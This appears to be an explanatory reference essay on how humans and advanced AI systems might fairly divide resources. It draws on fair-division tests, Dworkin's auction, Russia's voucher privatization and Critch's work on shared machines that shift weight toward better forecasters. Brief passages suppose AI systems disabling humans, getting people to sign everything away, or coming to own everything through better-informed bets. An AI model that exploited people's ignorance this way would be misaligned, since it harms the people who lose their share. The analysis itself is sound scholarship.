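# Actual and Idealized Human Preferences as the Basis for Claims Against AI

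## What does a fair share mean when one party does not understand what is being divided?

Fair division is the study of how to split goods, such as land, an inheritance or a divorcing couple's property, among parties who want different things from them. Its standard rules measure each party's share by that party's own preferences. If two sisters split an estate and each likes her half better than the other's, the split is fair under these rules, whether or not the sisters ought to have those preferences.

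A fair share is hard to define when one party knows far less about the goods than the other. Suppose humans and advanced AI systems one day agree on who gets which matter, energy, territory and technologies, on Earth and perhaps far beyond it. People might accept a share that satisfies them at the time but that they would have refused had they understood the rest. It is then unclear whether their fair share should be judged by the wants they had or by the wants they would have had with that understanding.

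### Why anyone discusses such a division

Under current law, AI systems own nothing and are the property of the companies that build them. A contract between a person and an AI system is unenforceable at best. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. They expect future AI systems to have goals that people do not share, and they argue that each side would then do best to disable the other first. The proposed rights would give both sides something to lose. Humans might, for instance, trade computing power for the cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from such a trade because each gives up something it values less than what it gets.

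These bargains are small by design. Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be too large to enforce, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But they also envisage many billions of ordinary agreements, which together would divide much of the world.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) covers deals that states and individuals might make before AI systems begin to accelerate research dramatically. The United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take nearly everything. Individuals might trade on the chance that somebody will one day auction titles to stars. Some of these deals are possible only while the parties are still uncertain, which is the case for making them early. *Notes on cooperating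 with unaligned AIs* considers deals between humans and AI systems, and asks whether humans should offer the systems part of the future in return for help, or for not seizing power. The author considers offering as much as half, but hesitates.

Any such compact might well fail to hold. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists commitment problems among the obstacles. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, the balance of power shifts and earlier promises lose their credibility. *On Owning Galaxies* goes further, predicting that a vastly superhuman AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away, even if it nominally respected property rights. The fairness of a compact's terms hardly matters if no compact can bind. But even a binding compact with an AI that never lied or threatened would leave the gap in understanding.

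### Three tests of a division

A *claim* is what one party to a division may justly demand as its share. A *valuation* is the worth a party assigns to each resource or bundle of resources, based on its own preferences and beliefs. The usual tests of fairness take valuations as inputs, regardless of how the parties formed them.

An invented case shows how the tests work. Humans and AI systems, each treated as a single party, divide a river valley and a desert, either of which they can cut into pieces of any size. Each party spreads 100 points over the two goods.

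| | River valley | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70 | 30 |
| AI systems | 40 | 60 |

If the valuations are additive, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, then half the valley plus half the desert is worth 50 to either party.

A two-party division is *proportional* if each party gets at least half of the total value by its own valuation. It is *envy-free* if neither party prefers the other's share to its own. It is *Pareto efficient* if no other division would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

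Splitting both the valley and the desert in half gives each side 50 points. That division is proportional and envy-free, but it is wasteful, because both sides do better if humans take the whole valley, for 70 points, and AI systems take the whole desert, for 60. The second division is proportional, envy-free and Pareto efficient. Giving everything to the AI systems is also Pareto efficient, since any change that helped humans would leave the AI systems with less, so efficiency alone does not guarantee humans any share.

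With two parties and additive valuations, the first two tests always give the same result. If humans value all the goods at 100 points and their own share at *v*, they value the rest, which the AI systems hold, at 100 − *v*. Humans are free of envy when *v* is at least 100 − *v*, that is, when *v* is at least 50. The same holds for the AI systems.

The equivalence depends on both assumptions. Among three parties, someone can value her own share at a third of the total and still envy a neighbour whose share she values at half. Additivity fails when goods are useful only together. If one side gets a reactor, the other gets the only fuel, and each is worthless alone, then neither side envies the other, but neither has half of what the reactor and fuel are worth together.

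The word "half" also contains a moral assumption, because the tests count parties and give each equal standing. The arithmetic cannot settle whether AI systems have any just claim at all, or whether eight billion people should count as one party against them.

### Dworkin's auction

In a 1981 article on what it means to give people equal resources, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a procedure for reaching an envy-free division. He imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island where nobody owns anything and resources are scarce. Each survivor receives the same number of tokens, which are good only for bidding. An auctioneer names a price for every lot and asks who would buy what, then raises the price of lots that too many people want and lowers the price of lots that nobody wants, until everything sells.

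At the end, no survivor prefers another's bundle to their own. They all had the same number of tokens and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another's bundle could have bought it, or one just like it, instead of their own.

The bundles can look very unequal. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming, which can be equal shares because so many people want to live in Manhattan. The auction price of a lot reflects what others give up when someone takes it. On this view, a share should depend on the ambitions of both the person who gets it and everyone who goes without it.

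So the auction measures shares by bids, and a bid reflects what the bidder thinks the lot is for. In the valley and desert example, suppose humans and AI systems have 100 tokens each. With the valuations in the table, humans spend everything on the valley, AI systems spend everything on the desert, and each good sells for 100. Now suppose humans learn before the bidding that the desert holds something they would badly want, so they value the valley at 30 and the desert at 70. The price of the desert rises to 120 and that of the valley falls to 80. Humans now buy five-sixths of the desert, and AI systems buy the whole valley and the remaining sixth of the desert. Both auctions end without envy, but the divisions are nearly opposite, even though the land and the AI systems' wants are the same.

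The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Dworkin's auction* (2004) that the thought experiment cannot support a general presumption in favour of markets, although Dworkin believed it could. Heath sees no conceptual connection between the auction and freedom from envy. The even split of valley and desert supports him on this point, since it is envy-free and involved no bidding. He also argues that Dworkin did not appreciate how idealized the conditions for his results are.

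Those conditions should include knowledge of the lots. Leaving it out is forgivable on an island of castaways, because everyone is about equally ignorant of what lies in the hills. It is much harder to excuse when one bidder understands physics and engineering far better than the other does, and perhaps understands the other bidder far better than they understand themselves.

The argument that no bidder in the auction will envy another's share also assumes that no single bidder can move prices, which is roughly true when there are many bidders. With one human party and one AI party, each side's bids largely set the prices, and a party that can guess the other's valuation may gain by misstating its own.

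### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not understanding" a resource covers several different conditions, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest is *uncertainty about the value of a known resource*. A mining company may not know how much ore a hill contains, but it knows what ore is and can put odds on the amount. Such bidders can name a sensible price and buy insurance. Dworkin relied on insurance to deal with luck after the auction. If a farmer could have insured his crops but preferred to spend the money elsewhere, a failed harvest does not show that his resources were unequal. Forethought's titles to stars also belong here, since the parties can describe what they are trading and are unsure only whether it will ever be worth anything.

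People can still do badly under plain uncertainty. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* discusses a scenario in which people receive claims to galaxies and may sell them. It compares this with Russia after the Soviet collapse, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The comparison does not show why they sold. Some may have misjudged the companies, and others may have needed cash.

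*Unawareness of a use* is worse. In 1930 the owners of a mine could have priced uranium ore for the radium in it or for colouring glass, but not as reactor fuel, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. Fission was not on their list of possibilities, so they could not assign it even a low probability or insure against it. In a division with AI systems, one party might know of a use that the other does not.

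Galaxies may already be an example. Most people asked to price one would probably think of it as scenery, or as land too far away to visit. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* argues that a galaxy's real value is its usable energy, which could run a person's own mind, so the holder of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the holder of one. This is speculative, but people who have never heard the idea can't decide how much weight to give it when they price a galaxy.

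The last kind is *an unformed taste*. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, the philosopher Richard Arneson describes someone choosing between a bottle of jug wine and a volume of Shelley as a birthday present for a friend devoted to lowbrow pleasures. The friend would prefer the poetry if his tastes could change without effort or sacrifice, but they are fixed, so the wine will do him more good. The giver could read him every true statement about Shelley without making him want the book, because he lacks the capacity to enjoy it. He could get that capacity only through experience or training, if at all.

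### Three bases for a claim

A human claim could rest on any of three sets of preferences. *Actual preferences* are what people want now, with their present knowledge. *Informed preferences* are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error but kept the same basic values. *Idealized preferences* are what people would want after some specified improvement, which may be as modest as the one that defines informed preferences or may include new experience, moral reflection or enhanced minds.

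The bases differ in which kinds of ignorance they correct for. Actual preferences correct for none, though people who know they are uncertain can allow for it when they bargain. Informed preferences correct for uncertainty about value and unawareness of a use, since in both cases the person lacks facts. They need not correct for an unformed taste. To count the worth of Shelley's poems to someone who has never learned to enjoy poetry, we have to imagine him with different tastes, which goes beyond giving him facts.

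The border between informing a person's preferences and revising her values is not perfectly sharp. Arneson defines a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thorough and calm deliberation with full pertinent information and no mistakes in reasoning. These sound like informed preferences, but he allows the deliberation to remove wants that have a large place in her conception of a good life. He therefore distinguishes *first-best* preferences, which assume that she can be corrected without difficulty, from *second-best* ones, such as the preference for the jug wine, which take into account how firmly she would resist correction.

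With enough improvement, a person may become barely recognizable. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos among different value systems, quotes a passage in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a cognitively enhanced version of himself whose ideal world is full of light moving among tiny mirrored machines. The enhanced Carlsmith cannot explain its appeal to the present one. Someone who claimed resources on the basis of such preferences would be claiming them for a purpose they do not understand and might not want.

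Dworkin also relied on hypothetical choices, though without invoking enhanced minds. A person born with a severe disability could never have bought insurance against it, so Dworkin asked what cover people would have bought if they had not known whether they would need it, and proposed to tax and compensate everyone accordingly. The Pomona College notes include the objection that a policy someone never chose to buy does not turn her bad luck into her own choice. A similar objection applies to informed preferences, because the people who sign a compact with AI systems will not be the informed people whose preferences it cites.

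## How can a division that people accept as fair shortchange them?

A division can be proportional, envy-free and Pareto efficient and still leave one party with a small fraction of what it would have demanded if it had understood the goods. One wrong number in that party's valuation is enough to cause this, and the number could be very wrong for goods as unfamiliar as galaxies.

### Near and distant resources

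The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* calls it a happy coincidence that ordinary and unusual human values need different resources. Ordinary wants, such as raising children or going to parties, need little beyond the Earth and its surroundings (the *near* resources). More unusual aims, such as maximizing the total wellbeing in the universe, need enormous amounts of matter and energy but not the Earth in particular, so the other reachable stars and galaxies (the *distant* resources) suit them better. The essay therefore proposes giving near resources to ordinary values and distant resources to unusual ones, in shells around the Earth. Life in the innermost shell resembles the present without its atrocities, while the outermost may contain no minds at all. Under this division, each set of values is about 99% satisfied.

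The author puts the chance of such a future at only about 5%. It assumes, among other things, that ordinary values will stay focused on near resources, which the author considers 45% likely.

The essay illustrates the idea with two sets of human values. The same numbers work for humans and AI systems if each is again treated as a single party and all resources can be divided into pieces of any size.

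| | Near resources | Distant resources |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 |
| AI systems | 1 | 100 |

Humans take everything near and the AI systems take everything distant. Each side gets 100 of the 101 points it sees, or 99%, and neither would swap its share for the other's.

If the point values are right, standard bargaining theory also supports this division. Suppose that if talks fail, each side gets half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, worth 50.5 points to each side. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. Here, humans get everything near and the AI systems get everything distant, so each side gains 49.5 points.

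### One wrong number

Suppose informed humans would value the distant resources at *w* points instead of 1, and would still value the near ones at 100. (The application to humans and AI systems and the arithmetic that follows are this reference's own.) The human share is then worth 100 out of 100 + *w* points, which is half the total when *w* = 100 and about 9% when *w* = 1,000.

To bring humans back up to a proportional share, the AI systems would have to give up some fraction *s* of the distant resources. Humans would then hold 100 + *sw* points, and they need half of the total, which is 50 + *w*/2. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives

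*s* = 1/2 − 50/*w*.

| Informed value of distant resources (*w*) | Worth of the near resources alone to informed humans | Part of the distant resources humans also need (*s*) | What the AI systems keep, by their own valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | none | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | none | 99% |
| 200 | 33% | 25% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 45% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 49.5% | 50% |

The formula is useful only between *w* = 100 and *w* = 10,000. Below 100 it gives a negative number, because the near resources are already worth more than half. Above 10,000, informed humans would favour distant resources even more strongly than the AI systems do. Humans would then do better to give up some of the Earth for more galaxies, and the formula would leave the AI systems with slightly less than half. Finding a share that is fair over a whole range of *w* is a different problem.

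The bargaining rule fails along with the fairness tests. At *w* = 1,000, half of everything is worth 550 points to informed humans, while the near resources alone are worth 100, so people who think they gained 49.5 points by signing have lost 450. If both sides had bargained using the informed valuation, Nash's rule would have given humans all the near resources and about 47% of the distant ones. Each side would then have valued its share at about 52% of the total, barely more than the fallback. Most of the apparent gain from trade came from the mistake, which made the two sides seem to want different things when informed humans would have wanted mostly the same thing as the AI systems.

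The tests don't reveal this, because *w* is not one of the stated valuations. If asked whether they would prefer the other share, the humans would sincerely say no, since they are comparing 100 points with 1. Testing for Pareto efficiency would not expose the problem even with the correct valuation. At *w* = 1,000, the original division is still efficient, because no change would help humans without making the AI systems worse off.

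For the same reason, people who learn the truth after signing cannot fix the division by trading. The AI systems value all the near resources at 1 point, the same as 1% of the distant ones, so humans who handed over the whole Earth and its surroundings could get at most 1% of the distant resources in return. They would give up resources worth 100 points to them for resources worth 10. Forethought adds that bad early sales become practically impossible to recover from once people can no longer easily earn back wealth by working.

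### Where the error can come from

*Unawareness of a use* produces the error most directly. People who think of a galaxy as scenery can honestly add up every use they know of and get 1. If they have missed a use worth 999 points, *w* is 1,000, and adding more carefully will not reveal the missing use. Forethought describes someone who trades away future resources because they do not expect to value having much more than they have now, and who later realizes how many selfish and moral uses those resources had.

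Under *uncertainty about the value of a known resource*, a low price may be sound even if the resource turns out to be precious. Suppose people think the distant resources have a one in a thousand chance of being worth 1,000 points and are otherwise worthless. The expected value is then 1 point. If those odds were reasonable, people who sold at that price and later saw the resources turn out to be valuable simply lost a bet. But if the evidence available at the time supported a one in ten chance, they should have valued the resources at 100 points, and their share was worth only half of the total from the start. Forethought similarly distinguishes regret over how a deal turned out from regret over the reasoning that led to it.

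*An unformed taste* does not change *w*, because *w* stands for informed preferences. If someone would first have to learn to enjoy what a galaxy could provide, only idealized preferences could support a larger claim for them.

Some people may also want little beyond the Earth, and have satiable preferences that no fact or experience would change. For them, the bargain in *Stratified Utopia* is as good as it looks. Whether informed people would put *w* well above 1 is an empirical question that can't be settled by the arithmetic.

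Humans could also be wrong about the 100 points they assign to the near resources. Only the ratio between the two valuations matters, so overrating the near resources tenfold shortchanges them as much as underrating the distant ones tenfold. If informed humans would value the near resources at only 10 points, the original division gives them just half of the total value once the distant resources are worth 10.

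People could also overrate the distant resources. Suppose excited talk about galaxies leads humans to value them at 40,000 points, when informed humans would still say 1. Then a division that gives the AI systems the entire Earth and its surroundings, plus 49.5% of the distant resources, passes all three tests. Humans gladly accept the remaining 50.5%, but get only about 0.5% of the total value as informed humans would judge it. An adviser who exaggerated the value of distant resources could therefore do people far more harm than one who never mentioned them.

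### Russia's vouchers

In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that were equal claims to assets few of them knew how to price. Forethought cites this as a warning about dividing galaxies. In its account, most people were struggling through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth. Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

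Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who all took part in the reform, describe the voucher programme in *Privatizing Russia* (1993). From October 1992, Russians could pay 25 rubles, about five US cents, at a local savings bank for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Holders could bid it for shares in a state company at auction, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. According to the Irish Times article *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, 144 million people received vouchers.

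The vouchers were equal, but they did not give people an equal claim on all of Russian industry. Before a company's public auction, its workers and managers chose a package of privileges. In 78% of companies they took 51% of the shares, with full voting rights, at a price tied to the company's July 1992 book value, which inflation had made very low. The auctions then offered the public about 22% of an average company. The most valuable natural-resource industries were not for sale in the first months. *Voucher Privatization Funds* reports that investment funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but ended with an ownership share of only 5.7%. That gap is roughly what one would expect if vouchers could buy only about a quarter of the shares.

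By their own account, most people did not sell their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reports a survey of 1,201 Russians shortly before the vouchers expired in mid-1994. Thirty per cent had sold their voucher, 28% had put it into a fund and 18% had invested it in a company, in most cases their own employer. Another 12% had given it away, and 12% said they would do nothing with it. Some sellers had waited, since the prices they received ranged from 3,600 rubles in the summer of 1993 to 42,000 the following March.

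But Forethought is right that the sums were trivial. Boycko and colleagues calculate that auction prices up to mid-1993 valued all of Russian industry at about $5 billion, or $10 billion at most, roughly the value of one large American corporation. The truck maker ZIL, which had more than 100,000 employees and a large piece of Moscow real estate, was valued at about $16 million.

### Why the price was so low

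The public's ignorance does not fully explain the low price, because better-informed buyers should have bid it up, and foreigners were free to take part. Boycko and colleagues consider other explanations. Much of the machinery was outdated, but Russian manufacturing wages were about a tenth of Western ones, which suggests the companies should have been worth about a tenth as much as Western ones, and per employee they sold for about a thousandth of what American manufacturers were worth. A shortage of money does not explain the price either, since perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 alone.

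They conclude that buyers expected to be robbed. Workers, managers and the government would together take about 99% of a company's value before outside shareholders received anything. Managers refused to record share sales, rigged shareholder votes and physically threatened challengers. When President Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament in October 1993 and private property looked a little safer, the voucher price doubled. This explanation comes from people defending their own programme, so some caution is in order, but it is hard to see how sellers' ignorance could explain that jump.

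The market price of a voucher doesn't explain why particular people accepted it. It helps to ask whether a seller would have kept her voucher if someone had explained it to her, and whether she would have kept it if someone had lent her money.

An explanation of the vouchers would have helped some people. In The Moscow Times' *For a Family, What Is a Voucher Worth?*, Evelina Skvortsova, a 54-year-old scientist at a geophysics institute, says, "I have no idea what this piece of paper means". Better information would have helped investors too. According to ARKA's *The Worth of Voucher*, a voucher exchanged in Moscow bought 50 shares in the gas company Gazprom, while one exchanged in the republic of Mari El bought 5,900. The Moscow shares were later worth about $500 and the Mari El shares about $60,000. Nobody could have known the later prices, but investors could, at least in principle, have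 known the exchange ratios.

For others, the problem was clearly a lack of money. Guriev and Rachinsky (2006), in *The Evolution of Personal Wealth in the Former Soviet Union*, describe a later round of selling in the mid-1990s, when many employers had stopped paying wages on time. Workers desperate for cash sold their company shares at very low prices, and knowing more about equity markets would have done little to help them.

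On its own, inflation is a reason to keep a claim on a factory, since the rubles from selling it will soon buy less. But inflation also erodes the value of people's savings and wages, and it pushes them to sell mainly by making them poor. It may also have confused them about what the voucher was worth, because its printed value stayed at 10,000 rubles while the ruble lost value.

Many people sold because they did not trust the scheme, according to *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, a Moscow Times editorial from the programme's last month. Television news regularly showed investors in unlicensed funds that had collapsed and whose directors had disappeared with the proceeds. If Boycko and colleagues are right about the 99%, these sellers understood their position rather well, because a share was worth very little to an outsider, even if it was worth a lot to the factory's manager.

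No one can say how much each cause contributed. Alexeev (1999), in *The effect of privatization on wealth distribution in Russia*, considers even the programme's overall effect on wealth almost impossible to measure because reliable data is lacking.

It is clearer who gained. Ownership was widely spread at first. A later book by Boycko and colleagues, also called *Privatizing Russia*, reports that 40 million Russians held company shares by July 1994. But two small surveys from 1993, covering 55 companies in total, found that managers and workers together held 60 to 70% of their companies' shares. Guriev and Rachinsky report that over the following years, shares passed from workers and pensioners to managers and outside majority owners. By 2003, 22 business groups accounted for about 40% of sales and employment in a sample covering three-quarters of Russian industry.

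Guriev and Rachinsky find that only three of the 22 groups owed their fortunes to loans-for-shares, a separate scheme to which people often trace them. In that scheme, the government borrowed from private banks against its shares in natural-resource companies and never intended to repay, and the banks rigged the auctions that followed. Most of the other groups grew out of voucher privatization or bought companies from the people who already ran them. So Forethought is right about the outcome, but the insiders benefited at least as much from the programme's rules and weak courts as from the public's ignorance.

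The Russian case also complicates the choice of *w*. At *w* = 1,000, the 45% of distant resources that humans need for a proportional share is worth 450 points. If they could expect to keep only a tenth of that 45%, like minority shareholders among much stronger insiders, it would be worth 45 points, and selling it for little might be sensible. Teaching people what galaxies are good for would then increase their nominal claim but not help them keep the galaxies.

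## What happens when humans and AI make deals on different beliefs?

Two parties who disagree about the future can both expect to gain from a bet, even if they want the same things. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-in-three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. If they bet their dollars against each other on the price, each expects to end up with $1.33, although they have only two dollars between them.

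A long-term agreement between humans and AI systems could contain many such bets, even if nobody called them bets. Its terms would depend on things nobody knows at signing, such as whether a technology will work or which side will be stronger in twenty years. If AI systems forecast these things better than people do, people will tend to lose on terms they gladly accepted. They can lose even if they know exactly what every resource is worth to them.

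### Two parties share a machine

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that it is hard to keep bets out of an efficient agreement. He considered two parties who build one machine to act for both of them, and asked how it must behave for their agreement to be Pareto efficient.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) repeats an earlier example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split. A robot that put fixed weights on their two utilities could not give both of them an expected 27, because the colour doesn't affect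 how much either of them enjoys cake.

The general argument is short. A policy fixes what the machine will do after every possible series of observations, and each party scores it by its own expected utility, using its own beliefs. The parties may also let the machine choose between policies at random, so the pairs of scores they can reach form a convex shape, and every Pareto efficient policy lies on its outer edge. Such a policy maximizes

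*h* × (human expected utility, by human beliefs) + *a* × (AI expected utility, by AI beliefs)

for some weights *h* and *a* that add up to 1. (Critch's parties are people, companies or states. Putting humans and AI systems in their place is this reference's own extension.)

An expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, and a series of observations counts in a party's average in proportion to how likely that party thought it was. So once the machine has observed some series *o*, it must choose the action that maximizes

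*h* × *p*(*o*) × (human expected utility given *o*) + *a* × *q*(*o*) × (AI expected utility given *o*),

where *p*(*o*) and *q*(*o*) are the probabilities that humans and AI systems gave to *o* in advance, taking the machine's own actions as given. The weights now in force are *h* × *p*(*o*) and *a* × *q*(*o*). Each new observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability that party assigned to it, and only the ratio between the two weights matters.

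If the parties share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If they don't, the machine gradually gives more weight to the wishes of the party that predicts better. Critch remarks that the machine acts as if good predictions were evidence of good values, although nobody built in that assumption.

The theorem does not fix the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over *h* and *a*.

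### Ten correct predictions

Suppose humans and AI systems start with equal weights, and the machine makes ten yes-or-no observations before it divides anything. For each one, the AI systems give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and humans give it 0.6. All ten turn out to be "yes", and each multiplies the ratio of AI weight to human weight by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

| "Yes" observations in a row | AI weight divided by human weight | Human weight |
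|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 58 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 130 | 0.8% |

How much humans get with a weight of 1.7% depends on what the parties want. If doubling its share is worth the same to a party no matter how much it already has, each party's share equals its weight, and humans end up with 1.7% of everything.

The outcome changes more abruptly with the near and distant resources from the previous section, where humans value the near ones at 100 points and the distant ones at 1, and the AI systems do the reverse. The machine gives the near resources to humans until the AI systems have more than 100 times the humans' weight. Humans therefore keep the whole Earth through the AI systems' first eleven correct predictions and lose all of it after the twelfth.

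Humans might well sign a compact that runs for twelve observations. They believe there is only a 0.2% chance of twelve "yes" observations in a row, which would lose them the Earth, and a 33% chance of enough "no" observations to win them the distant resources as well. They therefore expect to gain about 0.1 points compared with keeping the Earth. The AI systems expect to gain about 0.2 points, because they see a 28% chance of winning the Earth and only about a one-in-2,000 chance of losing the distant resources. If the AI systems' beliefs are right, humans lose 28 points on average by signing.

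The weights shift toward whichever side predicts more accurately. Every "no" would have cut the ratio of the AI systems' weight to humans' weight to a quarter of its previous value, because humans gave "no" a probability of 0.4 and the AI systems gave it only 0.1. In the long run, weight shifts toward humans if "yes" occurs less than about 77% of the time. If "yes" occurs 90% of the time, a hundred observations typically leave humans with about one seven-billionth of the total weight.

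### When the other side knows more

Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and still doesn't want to change its mind. In a footnote, Critch and Russell relax this assumption slightly, requiring only a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot resolve.

That is a strong assumption to make about humans and a better-informed AI. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she has not, she should treat his opinion as evidence. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in return for his information. In the twelve-observation compact, humans who came to share the AI systems' figure of 0.9 would have no disagreement left to bet on, and would keep the Earth whatever happened.

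An opinion can be very informative even if its holder gives no reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret, put it back, and judge whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think hers is probably the only one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. If the two hear each other's answers, they will change their minds too.

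The same reasoning limits betting. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) cites a well-known theorem that private information alone cannot make rational people trade with each other if they started from the same beliefs. When a better-informed party offers a bet, the offer suggests that the bet is a bad one to take.

So if people keep betting against AI systems, there must be another explanation. They may be overconfident, or they may not realize how much the systems know. They may also suspect the systems of lying about their beliefs, in which case even perfectly reasonable people can continue to disagree with them. Critch's theorem would then apply, and the humans would lose weight under the deal even though their distrust was justified.

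### The same process in markets

Ordinary markets can shift wealth in the same way, without a shared machine. Alvaro Sandroni, in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in 2006, studied long-lived traders who differ in how accurately they predict events. They found that the less accurate traders' share of total consumption shrinks towards zero, whatever their attitude to risk. The reason is close to Critch's. An ideal market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, in which each trader's influence rises and falls with the probability she had assigned to the events that occurred.

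This result requires strong conditions. Traders must be able to trade on every contingency and be equally patient, and the total supply of goods must neither vanish nor grow without limit. A more patient side can survive with worse beliefs because it saves more. With the probabilities used above, and assuming the AI systems' 0.9 is correct, humans would keep up only if AI systems discounted the next period about 20% more heavily than humans did. If some contingencies cannot be traded, traders with mistaken beliefs can survive and may even do better than accurate ones, for instance because their mistakes lead them to save more.

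The conditions suggest that limiting what people can pledge would give them some crude protection, since they can't lose their future income or their home in a bet if they can't pledge it. Complete markets, which economists usually regard as an ideal, remove that protection. The theorem shows that honest trading at fair-looking prices is enough for AI systems to come to own everything, but it doesn't predict how quickly this would happen, because real markets are far from complete.

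### Does agreement justify the deal?

Economists usually treat a deal that everybody wants as an improvement. According to the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In a 1997 article, Mongin objects that people can prefer the same option for contradictory reasons. He calls this *spurious unanimity*.

Mongin imagines a poor country whose people must decide whether to let an international organization build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour, at no cost to them. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and techniques to sweep away the country's backward way of life. The others treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening it. Both groups cannot be right. Mongin argues that the organization should not cite their agreement as a reason to build, because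 a bare preference is not a reason and the reasons behind these preferences conflict. The agreement is not a reason to refuse, either.

Gilboa and colleagues reject the view that beliefs are as personal as tastes, which would let Alice trade on her view of the oil price just as she may trade a banana for an apple because she likes apples. They argue that a taste cannot be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill hold incompatible beliefs about the same event. People also ask experts about probabilities, but it would be odd to ask an expert whether one likes bananas. Mongin goes further and finds spurious unanimity even where the consequences are certain and people only weigh them differently. That seems too broad, because it could cast doubt on ordinary trades, such as a valley for a desert.

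Another reply, harder to answer, is that adults may bet if they like. Brunnermeier and colleagues answer it with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure that it was not. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. On average, each expected to gain $35 and the other to lose $85. Each therefore knowingly accepted a bet that he believed would hurt the other more than it helped him.

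This matters a lot when one party to a deal forecasts better than the other. In the twelve-observation compact, the AI systems expect to gain 0.2 points and expect humans to lose 28, so they cannot honestly claim that the deal is good for humans. They can only point out that humans agreed to it, which is a weak defence if humans agreed because they were mistaken.

### Judging a deal without knowing who is right

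The pillow bet is good for both Joe and Bob *ex ante*, judged by what they believe when they agree, but bad for one of them *ex post*, judged by how things turn out. Some economists accept the Pareto principle only ex post. But anyone who has to judge a compact before its outcome is known still needs a probability, and Mongin complains that these economists do not explain where to get one. An outside judge may have no idea whether humans or AI systems are better at forecasting a particular event.

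One test that avoids the problem is the *no-betting* condition, proposed by Gilboa and colleagues. Under this condition, a deal counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it. The cake bet fails the second requirement because Alice prefers it to an even split only if she thinks the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one-third. To apply this requirement, a judge needs to know what the parties want but not what they believe.

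The *belief-neutral* criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues goes further, because it can rank a bet below no bet even when both parties want to bet. The judge evaluates everyone's welfare using a single belief, then repeats this for every belief between those of the parties. If an arrangement is worse under all of these beliefs, the criterion ranks it lower, whoever is right. An even split of the cake produces a total utility of 40 and the bet produces 30, whatever the colour. The pillow bet likewise moves $100 from one man to the other and always destroys a $50 pillow.

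Often the answer does depend on whose beliefs are used. In a variation, Bob thinks the pillow contains poison, and removing it from circulation would be worth $100. The bet then creates value under Bob's beliefs and destroys it under Joe's, so the criterion is inconclusive. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases. They also require the judge to be sure that someone's beliefs are distorted, and they call their approach "collective paternalism".

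The truth also doesn't have to lie between the two parties' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues point out that once we know someone is wrong, we can't rule out that everyone is, so they allow any shared belief. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the belief-neutral idea and examines which belief a planner should use when she fears that everyone's beliefs are misspecified. This is a real worry for humans and AI systems, since both could be badly wrong about a world that neither has seen.

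### Bets and insurance

A ban on all deals between parties with different beliefs would also block useful insurance. Gilboa and colleagues describe a computer scientist, Agnes, with an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but cannot bear the risk. An investor, Barry, puts it at 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and offers to supply the $1 million in return for half the profit. Their deal passes the no-betting test because it does not depend on their disagreement. Both would still want it if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes.

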